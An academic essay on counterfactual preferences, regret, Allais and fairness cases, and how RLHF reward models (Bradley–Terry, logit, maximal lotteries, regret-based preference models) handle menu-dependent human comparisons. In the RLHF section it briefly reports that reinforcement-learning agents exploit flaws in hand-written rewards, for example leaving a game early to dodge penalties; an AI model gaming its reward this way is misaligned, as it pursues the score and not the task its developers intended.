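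This approach would be unnecessary if the value of a counterfactual always came from a fact about the actual world, such as a feeling of regret. Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of Conditionals*, argues that the desirability of a counterfactual cannot be reduced to that of factual propositions. The kidney case supports this view, since the doctor can care that Bob had a chance even if nobody feels better as a result.

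### Why expected utility needs both actualism and separability

With utilities attached to lists, Bradley and Stefánsson can state ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, as an equation:

u(⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩) = u(w).

One condition on preferences is that, once we know which world is actual, what would have happened otherwise makes no difference to its utility. A person who feels regret can satisfy this condition if the description of the actual world includes her regret.

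Separability differs from ethical actualism. Someone with separable preferences can care about what would have happened on tails, but how much she cares must not depend on what happens on heads. Suppose an official favours Bob. Even when the coin has landed heads, she is glad if Bob would have got the kidney on tails. She isn't an ethical actualist, because she cares about something that did not happen. But her preferences are separable, because she wants Bob to win on tails whoever wins on heads. The preferences of someone who cares about fair chances aren't separable, because she wants Bob to win on tails only if Ann wins on heads.

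Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, given centring, desirability takes the form of expected utility exactly when three conditions hold. The first is separability. The second is a restricted form of actualism, in which it does not matter what would have been true under a false supposition. The third is that the agent's probability for what would happen under a supposition does not depend on whether the supposition is true. Neither separability nor actualism implies the other.

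They also show that separability implausibly requires your beliefs to treat what would happen under one supposition as probabilistically independent of what would happen under any incompatible one. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The probability that you would find it if you opened the first box is one half, and the same is true of the second. Independence would give a probability of one quarter that you would find it if you opened the first box and would also find it if you opened the second. But that probability is zero, because there is only one prize.

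Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility. A follower of Savage could reply that the box example only shows the need to choose better states. If the states are "prize in the first box" and "prize in the second box", the person knows what each act would yield in each state, and the independence problem does not arise. Savage's theory also gives no probabilities to acts, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson's version treats acts as propositions that have probabilities. They anticipate part of this reply, and answer that if the theory is restricted to fully specified outcomes, the problem arises in fewer cases but does not disappear. Their argument therefore counts more against expected utility as a general theory of rational attitudes than against using it with well-chosen states.

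### Buchak's alternative

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak defended the Allais preference without using counterfactuals. She argued that a rational person may care about how a gamble's prizes are spread out, as well as about their average utility. Her theory adds a risk function r, which determines how much the person values a given chance of doing better. If a gamble yields y with probability p and a worse outcome x otherwise, its value is

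u(x) + r(p) · [u(y) − u(x)].

The person is sure of at least u(x), and r(p) is the weight she gives to the possible improvement. If r(p) = p, she maximizes expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, she is cautious. With more than two outcomes, r applies to the chance of getting at least a given amount, as in rank-dependent utility. But Buchak interprets r as part of what the person wants rather than as a distorted view of the odds.

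For the Allais lotteries, suppose utility equals money and r(p) = p^1.25. L1 is worth 0.9875 × 2,400 + 0.2501 × 100, or about £2,395, so she takes the sure £2,400 instead. L3 is worth about £625 and L4 about £623, so she takes L3 over L4.

Buchak's theory does not permit a preference for tossing the coin if the outcomes are only "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it". If these are equally good, the toss has the same value as either award whatever r is, because the possible improvement is zero. Otherwise, the value of the toss lies between theirs. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this a disadvantage, because they see the Allais and kidney preferences as examples of the same kind. But a defender of Buchak could reply that the Allais preferences concern a person's attitude to her own risks, while the kidney preferences concern what she owes to two patients, so there is no reason to expect one explanation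 for both. The defender could then use Buchak's theory for the Allais preferences and Broome's redescription for the kidney preferences.

### Objections to the counterfactual theory

Mongin and Baccelli criticise the use of Jeffrey's theory as a foundation for decision theory. They mainly target Bradley's 2017 book, but several of their objections also apply to Bradley and Stefánsson's article, which they cite as an even stronger rejection of expected utility.

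One problem is that Bolker's theorem does not determine a person's probabilities. Suppose a proposition has probability ½ and desirability 1, and its negation has probability ½ and desirability −1. The same preferences also fit probability ¾ and desirability ⅔ for the proposition, and probability ¼ and desirability −2 for its negation. Mongin and Baccelli point out that the expected-utility formula may no longer hold after such a change. This makes it harder to say which people the formula describes, which weakens the comparison between the two theories. The preference for a fair toss is unaffected, because every permitted change preserves the ranking of propositions.

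One way to determine the probabilities is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit, but Mongin and Baccelli find this assumption artificial. The philosopher James Joyce instead added a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the person thinks they are. This works, but it gives up the traditional aim of deriving beliefs and desires from preferences alone.

Mongin and Baccelli also object that the theorem gives every proposition except the impossible one a probability above zero. In game theory and planning, people often have to consider what they would do after an event they are certain will not happen. Mongin and Baccelli think we can learn more about the limits of expected utility from theories designed to explain the Allais choices, such as disappointment theory, than from Jeffrey's theory.

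Another difficulty is that the list of worlds has exactly one world for each supposition. This implies that if a coin was never tossed, there is still a fact about how it would have landed, which many philosophers doubt. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that their simple model implies this, but mention a more general version that does not.

### Keeping to a plan

A common argument against non-separable preferences is that people who have them cannot keep to their plans. Suppose someone facing L3 and L4 first learns whether her ticket is one of the 66 losing tickets numbered 35–100. If it isn't, she chooses between a sure £2,400 and a gamble with a 33 in 34 chance of £2,500. Planning to take the gamble is equivalent to L3, and planning to take the sure sum to L4.

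Suppose she follows Bell's disappointment rule with k = 0.5. At the start, L3 is worth about £1.90 more to her than L4, so she plans to gamble. If her ticket survives and she considers only the outcomes still possible, the gamble is worth about £2,391, so she takes the £2,400 instead. If she foresees this, she will pay up to £1.90 to have someone hold her to the original plan. A person whose preferences did not reverse could carry out the same plan for free.

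In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) call an agent dynamically consistent if any plan she finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable at each later point it leads to. Raiffa was among the first to connect this condition with the sure-thing principle, and in 1988 Peter Hammond used a similar condition to defend expected utility.

The argument relies on two assumptions that Bradley and Stefánsson call Consequentialism and Reduction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Consequentialism means that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. Reduction means that a plan is as good as a single act with the same outcome in every state. Someone with non-separable preferences who accepts both will sometimes abandon her plan. She can avoid this by predicting her later choice and planning around it, which in the example means settling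 for L4. Or she can resolve to gamble and stick to that, even though by then she would prefer the £2,400. Bradley and Stefánsson say most decision theorists think that a rational person plans around her later choices.

The economist Mark Machina rejected Consequentialism in 1989, arguing that it assumes separability over time, which someone with non-separable preferences has no reason to accept. Risks she has already borne still matter to her. If she preferred L3 because of how its parts fit together, she can still evaluate it as a whole after surviving the first draw. She then takes the gamble as planned.

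This reply is convincing in the kidney case. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann wins. If only the future mattered, the doctor would again prefer a toss to a direct award, and would keep tossing without ever giving anyone the kidney. But Bob has already had his chance. In the notation above, learning that the coin landed heads does not change the fact that Bob would have won on tails, so giving Ann the kidney is still fair.

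Bradley and Stefánsson defend the related view that people may value chances in themselves, and that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half its value. In *How valuable are chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) argue against Chance Neutrality, the principle that a proposition's chance of being true should not matter once we know whether it is true. They prove that if this principle holds and people match their beliefs to known chances, the value of a gamble must be a probability-weighted average, as in expected utility. They accept that beliefs should match known chances but deny that rationality requires the averaging, so they reject Chance Neutrality.

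People who value chances in this way may sometimes have reason to avoid free information. If the doctor already knew how the coin would land when assigning each patient a side, the assignment would amount to choosing the winner, and the toss would no longer give either patient a real chance. The doctor therefore has an obvious reason to avoid the information, although critics of non-separable preferences count such avoidance as a sign of irrationality.

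Machina's reply is less convincing for the Allais lotteries. Mongin and Baccelli argue that "bygones are bygones". Once the ticket has survived the first draw, winning £0 is disappointing because the person could have won £2,500, and this is equally true whether the first draw could have given her nothing, as in L3, or £2,400, as in L1. But if, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, she compares her winnings with what she recently expected, and she still has in mind that L3 would probably pay nothing, winning £0 may hurt less than it would have after L1. If instead her expectations adjust at once, the earlier risk no longer affects how she will feel, and she needs some other reason to let it affect her choice.

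How a plan is described matters even if the plan can be kept. Huttegger and Rothfus note that someone who maximises Jeffrey's desirability can be dynamically inconsistent if a plan is just the claim that one of its possible results will occur. A plan leading to results worth 0 or 10 can seem better than one leading to 1 or 11 if choosing the first is strong evidence for the 10 and choosing the second is strong evidence for the 1. They find that desirability fits better with dynamic consistency when plans are conditionals of the form "if this happens, I do that". But these conditionals are about what is actually the case, so the result does not by itself protect someone who cares about what would have happened from dynamic inconsistency.

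## What reward models assume about human comparisons

If preferences depend on the alternatives, that matters to anyone who uses people's choices to learn what they want, whether or not such preferences are rational. AI developers do this on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models to give answers that people like. The usual version of RLHF assumes that an answer is worth the same whatever the annotator compared it with.

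### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries behaviours and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Traditionally, a designer writes the rule for the reward. This works for a game with a score, but a rule that rewards helpful answers is hard to write, and systems often exploit mistakes in hand-written rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers the reward from people's judgements. In 2011, two research groups independently proposed learning from people's preferences between behaviours, and developers later adopted the approach for language models.

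Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The second step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers y to another answer y′ is

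P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(winner over loser).

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the same assumption about annotators. Each answer still has a score, but the score now depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce that answer than the original model was.

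### One score for each answer

Writing the score as r(x, y) assumes menu independence, because the score then depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the answer that appeared beside it. In regret theory, by contrast, an option has a value only relative to another option. The Bradley–Terry model allows annotators to be inconsistent, but it treats inconsistency as random variation around a fixed gap between two scores. It also links the preference rates for different pairs, so if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time.

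Suppose instead that annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Regret can produce such cycles. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each answer wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 20% with the other, so it wins half of them overall. Only equal scores predict this. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the annotators had tossed coins. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because a model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent a cycle.

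In practice, small chance effects in training will leave one answer with a slightly higher score, and the language model may then learn to give that answer every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, observed this in a small language model trained to name a favourite colour. The simulated annotators' preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle among red, green and blue, but the model always answered green.

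None of those simulated annotators had cyclic preferences. In one version of the example, Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The pooled comparisons therefore form a cycle, even though no individual ranking does. A single annotator with noisy cyclic preferences could produce the same totals. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need the same person to compare all three pairs.

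### Dog, cat and feline

Annotators sometimes choose from a longer list, for example when a customer-service worker picks one of several suggested replies. The usual formula for such choices, called the logit model, extends Bradley–Terry:

P(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′),

with the sum running over every answer on the list. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers depends only on their own scores, so it stays the same whatever else is on the list. This is Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

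*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a bad assumption for text. Suppose a language model is guessing people's favourite pet, and half like dogs and half like cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each gets half of the choices, so their scores are equal. If we add "feline", the formula gives each word a third. But "feline" is just another word for "cat", and dog lovers have no reason to switch to it. We would more sensibly expect "dog" to keep its half and "cat" and "feline" to get a quarter each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" then goes from 1 to 2, which Luce's condition forbids.

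The formula can describe a population in which each person adds her own taste for each option to a score that everyone shares, then picks the option with the highest total. For the formula to hold, a person's taste for one option must be statistically independent of her taste for any other. That might be roughly true of unrelated dinner recipes, but it is false for two ways of saying the same thing, because anyone who especially likes "cat" will also like "feline".

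### Three long answers and one short one

Xu and colleagues tested whether this could mislead a real reward model. They collected answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4, which added some information about Oppenheimer. To simulate annotators, they asked GPT-4 to pick its favourite answer, instructing it to favour concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70% of the time. These simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw.

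When each of the 800 training queries had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model almost always scored the GPT-4 answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of the choices in a separate test. When each query had three GPT-4 answers instead of one, the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, and its accuracy on the test, which still used pairs, fell below 50%. No human annotators took part. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, although they say that others gave similar results.

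A simple model explains the reversal. Suppose that a share m of people want an informative answer and the rest want a concise one, and that nobody minds which answer of the right kind she gets. Let a be the score of each informative answer and b the score of the concise one. With three informative answers and one concise answer on the list, the logit formula gives the concise answer a probability of

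e^b / (3e^a + e^b).

People actually choose it with probability 1 − m. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^(b − a) = 3(1 − m) / m.

The concise answer gets the higher score when the right-hand side is greater than 1, which happens when m is below 75%. If 70% of people want an informative answer, b exceeds a by about 0.25. The informative answers get 70% of the choices but make up 75% of the list, so each looks less popular than the concise one.

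With one answer of each kind, the same calculation gives e^(b − a) = (1 − m)/m, so the majority's answer scores higher whenever m is above 50%. The fault is mild with pairs, the most common format, because no near-copies split the majority's choices.

In practice, the answers on a list usually come from the language model that the developers are training. If the model already tends to write the kind of answer that most people want, the lists will contain many near-copies of that answer, so a better starting model can make the fault worse. Xu and colleagues' general formula implies that if 80% of a model's answers are of the preferred kind and each query has four answers, the preferred kind needs the support of about 66% of people to get the higher score. In simulations where 60% of people preferred it, training on longer lists produced models that almost always gave the less popular kind.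 The gap between the scores was small, but the training rewarded any gap more strongly as the data grew.

Xu and colleagues suggest that breaking each choice from a list into several pairwise choices might give more robust results. In the model above, whether this helps depends on how the developer gets the pairs. If she records the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, every person who picks the concise answer adds three wins over informative answers. Every person who picks an informative answer adds only one win over the concise one, so the threshold is still 75%. If annotators rank all four answers instead, each person adds three comparisons between the concise answer and an informative one, and the majority's answers score higher, as they should.

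Comparing answers in pairs does not protect every method. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model give different kinds of answer in proportion to how many people prefer them, and it scores each exact answer by the probability the model gives it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. The comparisons make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then has a total weight of 15 and the other has 100, so the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because people can word them in many more ways.

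These failures come from differences between people, not from reference dependence within one person. Each person in the model above prefers one kind of answer, whatever else is on the list. Data that violate Luce's condition are therefore not evidence that annotators feel regret or judge answers against a reference point.

### Another condition with the same name

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming it. Both are right because they mean different things by the phrase. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a condition from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It requires that a group's choice between two options depend only on how its members rank those two options.

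Their example has five people and three colours.

| | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Blue |
| Second choice | Green | Red |
| Third choice | Blue | Green |

If five people choose between red and blue, blue wins three to two. If green is added and everyone compares every pair, red beats green five times and blue twice, for 7 wins in total, while blue has 6 and green has 2. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that the Bradley–Terry method ranks options by these totals, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Red therefore gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

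Luce's condition still holds within the fitted model, because the odds of choosing red over blue are the same on every list. The social-choice condition fails, even though all five people have fixed rankings, because the scores depend on whether the data include green. Neither condition is about whether one person's values depend on her options.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the result as a failure because most people put blue first. A defender of the Borda count could reply that red is the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. This defence works only if the comparisons test each option fairly. In RLHF, developers decide which answers annotators compare and how often. If green rarely appeared, blue would score higher than red, so their sampling decisions can determine which answer the trained model gives.

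### Learning a preference for each pair

A model can also predict preferences without scoring each answer. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a function P(y over y′) that takes two answers and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. Because this probability doesn't have to come from the difference between two scores, the function can represent cyclic preferences.

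Without scores, training can't aim for the highest-scoring answer, so the method treats it as a game between two language models. Each produces an answer, and the model whose answer people prefer wins. The aim is a model whose lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that, if people who are indifferent choose at random, the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and that Fishburn, who also developed one of the 1982 theories of intransitive preference, studied in 1984. The rule picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average.

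If one answer beats every other in a pairwise vote, the lottery always picks it. If three answers form a perfectly balanced cycle, each gets a probability of 1/3. For an unbalanced cycle, suppose that 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The lottery then gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. These probabilities guarantee a win rate of at least 50% against any opponent. The Bradley–Terry method would rank A first, because A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, but a model that always answered A would lose to C 60% of the time.

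Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the approach on their colour examples, using 2,048 simulated comparisons each time. The model trained towards the maximal lottery answered blue in the five-person example whether or not green was available, and chose each colour about a third of the time when preferences formed a cycle. The model trained with ordinary RLHF switched from blue to red when they added green. These results confirm the theory, but they do not show how well the approach learns from real annotators, because the maximal-lottery method received the simulated voters' pairwise percentages directly and did not have to learn a preference function from people's judgements of text.

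The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule that always picks a definite winner can satisfy the social-choice condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. Maximal lotteries avoid this problem by choosing the winner by chance, and they satisfy a version of the condition that applies to preferences between lotteries. A third option can still affect how likely the other two are to win. In the unbalanced cycle, the lottery picks A with probability 1/6, but it always picks A if we remove C.

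A pairwise function can represent an annotator who follows regret theory, because that theory also compares two options at a time. It can't represent someone whose choice between A and B changes when C is also shown, because C is not an input. It also averages over people, so it gives the same result for one person with noisy cyclic preferences as for three people who each have an orderly ranking. It doesn't account for the strength of preferences, so three people who slightly prefer blue outvote two who strongly prefer red.

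An annotator sees two answers, but a user of a language model often sees only one. If the annotator prefers an answer partly because of how it looks next to the other one, that preference might disappear when the answer appears alone. In that case, a function that predicts the annotator's choices perfectly would still be a poor guide to what users want.

### How the question affects the answer

The Bradley–Terry model can handle random variation in annotators' choices. If an annotator prefers one answer to another in 75% of contexts, the model can represent this as a modest gap between the answers' scores. It is a more serious problem if her choice depends systematically on how a developer asks.

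One sign of this is that ratings and comparisons can disagree. This resembles preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases where one AI answer got the better rating and the other won the direct comparison. In one case, annotators who ranked the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. The paper attributes such disagreements to systematic effects of the type of feedback. But if different people gave the ratings and the rankings, some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

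Developers can also change how people compare options. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments on making people's preferences fit a chosen mathematical model. Training people to follow the model and giving them extra information as they compared both worked well. Changing the wording of the question had significant effects only for some models and settings. These interventions make the data easier to learn from, but the data then partly reflect the developers' choice of model.

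Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw a new page that presented one answer as their pick, and they had to explain why it was better. On four of these pages per person, it was the answer they had rejected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the written explanation did not mention the mistake, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

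People's explanations varied. In 21% of the swaps, they justified the answer they had rejected, citing details found only in that answer. In about 35%, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. In another 36%, the explanations were too vague to classify. Some people said afterwards that they had noticed a swap but not reported it at the time.

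Wu argues that preferences in RLHF are partly constructed when someone asks for them, but the experiment shows only that people often don't remember, or don't defend, what they chose a moment ago. The swap came after the computer had recorded the choice, so it could not have changed the training data, and nobody compared the same pair again. Forgetting or not defending a choice would be odd if people had strong preferences, but it is compatible with weak preferences that reliably favour one answer.

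In a further experiment, Wu tested the effect of wrongly recorded choices by reversing a share of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required reversing about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. We would also expect the form of the question to have the most influence on close comparisons.

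Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many annotations may not express any preference. They compared ratings that the same person had given to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI answers, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various prompts were, 36% did. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

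They then classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same answer to the same prompt. They attributed 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion, and 14 to preferences formed on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. Ratings could also change because a person has a genuine preference with a shifting reference point. For example, someone who has just read several excellent answers may rate an ordinary one lower than she would otherwise.

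Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency does not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also ratings rather than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

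None of these studies tests menu independence directly. The standard test looks for a decoy effect, using a design that Joel Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes this design and applies it to language models. Some people choose between two options, and others choose from the same two plus a decoy that is worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. The effect occurs if adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is better than it. A related test looks for a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a new one makes it the middle choice.

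To test for menu dependence in RLHF, an experimenter could offer annotators a concise answer and an informative one, then add a slightly worse version of the informative answer. If everyone has fixed preferences, the extra option can take choices away from the original two but can't make either more popular. A rise in the informative answer's share would therefore be evidence of menu dependence that differences between people could not explain. There appears to be no published test of this kind for decoy or compromise effects in people annotating AI outputs. Ordinary training data are unlikely to reveal these effects, because most annotators see only two answers at a time and rarely judge the same answer twice.

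## Reading human feedback as a judgement of regret

The Bradley–Terry model compares scores but does not specify what the scores measure. This matters most for robots and other systems that act over many steps, because annotators compare short clips of behaviour that may start in different places and stop before the task ends. Most developers assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead prefer the clip with the smaller shortfall from the best possible behaviour.

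### Partial return and optimal-policy regret

In reinforcement learning, a "state" is the system's situation at a given moment, such as a vehicle's position on a map, and not a way the world may turn out. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A segment is a sequence of states and actions, and each step in it earns a reward. The sum of these rewards is the segment's partial return. On the usual assumption, the chance that an annotator prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

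P(1 over 2) = logistic(return₁ − return₂),

where logistic(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score gap of d.

Regret requires two more quantities. The state value V*(s) is the total future reward that the system can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on. Q*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the advantage of the action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Knox and colleagues define a segment's regret as the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed:

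regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)].

The chance of preferring segment 1 is then logistic(regret₂ − regret₁). If every action has only one possible result, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, which leaves

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)].

For example, suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its destination. Two segments both begin five moves away. In one, the vehicle moves twice towards the destination, and in the other it moves twice in the wrong direction.

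| | Towards the destination | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of first state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of last state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Because the returns are equal, the partial-return model predicts that annotators will split evenly. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the first segment, which seems much closer to what people would do.

Regret also takes into account how bad the starting position was. Knox and colleagues describe one car that escapes an imminent crash with a scrape and another that drives from a safe position to the brink of a crash. The second car has the higher partial return because it has not crashed yet, but the first has the lower regret because it did as well as possible from where it began.

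### What the comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model would make people's comparisons more informative if people followed it exactly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of segments of a given length, are enough to work out which policies are optimal. The definition assumes that the learner uses the same model that generated the preferences and can consider every possible reward function.

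The regret model is provably identifiable, whether or not the annotators' choices contain random error. An optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the highest-ranked segments show which actions are best in each state.

Partial return can fail in three ways, one of which arises when annotators never make random errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of earning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the prize were 9. Annotators who compare returns give the same answers in both cases, since they prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. Annotators who compare regret prefer both risky segments to the safe one when the prize is 11, but prefer the safe one to both when the prize is 9.

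The second failure occurs even with noisy choices. If we add 2 to the reward for every move in the vehicle example, the difference in reward between two segments of equal length stays the same, so the comparisons do not change. But each move now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the best policy is to drive around forever without arriving. Developers often avoid this problem by making every run the same length. The third failure occurs when segments have only one step, because comparing them gives no information about the discount factor, which determines how quickly rewards lose value with delay.

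These proofs assume unlimited data, so Knox and colleagues also simulated 100 random delivery tasks with limited data. They generated preferences with each model, then used the same model to learn from them. The regret model produced near-optimal policies in more tasks at every dataset size. Neither the proofs nor the simulations show which model real people follow.

### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants drove the vehicle before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

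The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The improvement is small, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Where the difference in partial return was the same, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more.

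The researchers then used the preferences to learn reward functions and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 or more preferences, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model led to policies worse than moving at random.

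However, every action in this game had a predictable result. As the last formula shows, regret then equals minus the sum of the reward collected and the change in the value of the vehicle's position. Participants may therefore have been thinking about where each segment left the vehicle, without comparing its moves with better ones. The experiment is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a segment, but weaker evidence that they judge the quality of decisions.

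### Why this is not regret theory

Optimal-policy regret has little in common with regret in Loomes and Sugden's theory, in which regret changes the person's own utility. With optimal-policy regret, the hidden reward is separable, meaning that each step has its own reward and the total is their sum. Only the annotator's judgement of a segment depends on alternatives.

Optimal-policy regret and the regret of regret theory differ in the gamble with a prize of 11. If the system takes the risky action and loses 10, its optimal-policy regret is zero, because that action was the best available on average. In regret theory, a person who lost the same gamble would regret it strongly, because the safe action would have turned out better in the state that occurred. If the system plays safe, its optimal-policy regret is 0.5, the difference between the two actions' average payoffs, whether or not it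 would have won.

A system that minimises its expected optimal-policy regret also maximises its expected reward, because the best achievable total from the starting state is fixed. It therefore does not give up average reward to avoid large regrets. A segment's score does not depend on the segment shown beside it, so the model, unlike regret theory, keeps menu independence.

### Learning a policy without learning a reward

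Knox and colleagues' method was hard to apply outside small grids, because the learner had to estimate the best possible behaviour again each time it changed the reward function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to avoid this. They used a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In that version, the optimal policy π* and the advantage A* satisfy

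A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a | s),

where α sets how much variety counts. The learner can therefore replace a segment's advantages with the log-probabilities of its actions, and adjust the policy until these match the annotators' choices. It needs no separate reward function. For instance, let α be 1 and ignore discounting. If the policy gives each of the two actions in one segment a probability of 0.5, and each of the two in another a probability of 0.25, the predicted chance of preferring the first is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 80%.

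Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With many comparisons per segment, it did better on five of the six than a method that first learns a reward function. When learning from images, it trained 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter as many parameters. But a program had labelled these comparisons by estimating regret, so the test could not show that people judge this way. With 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, the results were mixed. The method scored 109 on one dataset, against 89 for the reward-learning method, and 48 against 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labelled the second dataset was following fixed rules.

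Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, objected that this method treats every segment as if an optimal policy had produced it. Suppose the best possible total from a state is 10. A mediocre policy makes a perfect first move, but its later mistakes will reduce the total to 4 on average. The advantage of that move is 0, because advantage is calculated as if perfect play follows. Cho and colleagues instead subtract the policy's expected total from the optimal one, which gives a regret of 6. Their method therefore labels each segment with the policy that generated it. Without these labels, they argue, a learner may attribute a bad result to chance when the cause was a bad policy.

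Their definition also differs from Knox and colleagues' by counting a policy's later errors against its earlier moves. If a policy is certain to make an error on its third move that lowers its return by 6, the regrets of the three steps sum to 18, compared with 6 on Knox and colleagues' definition.

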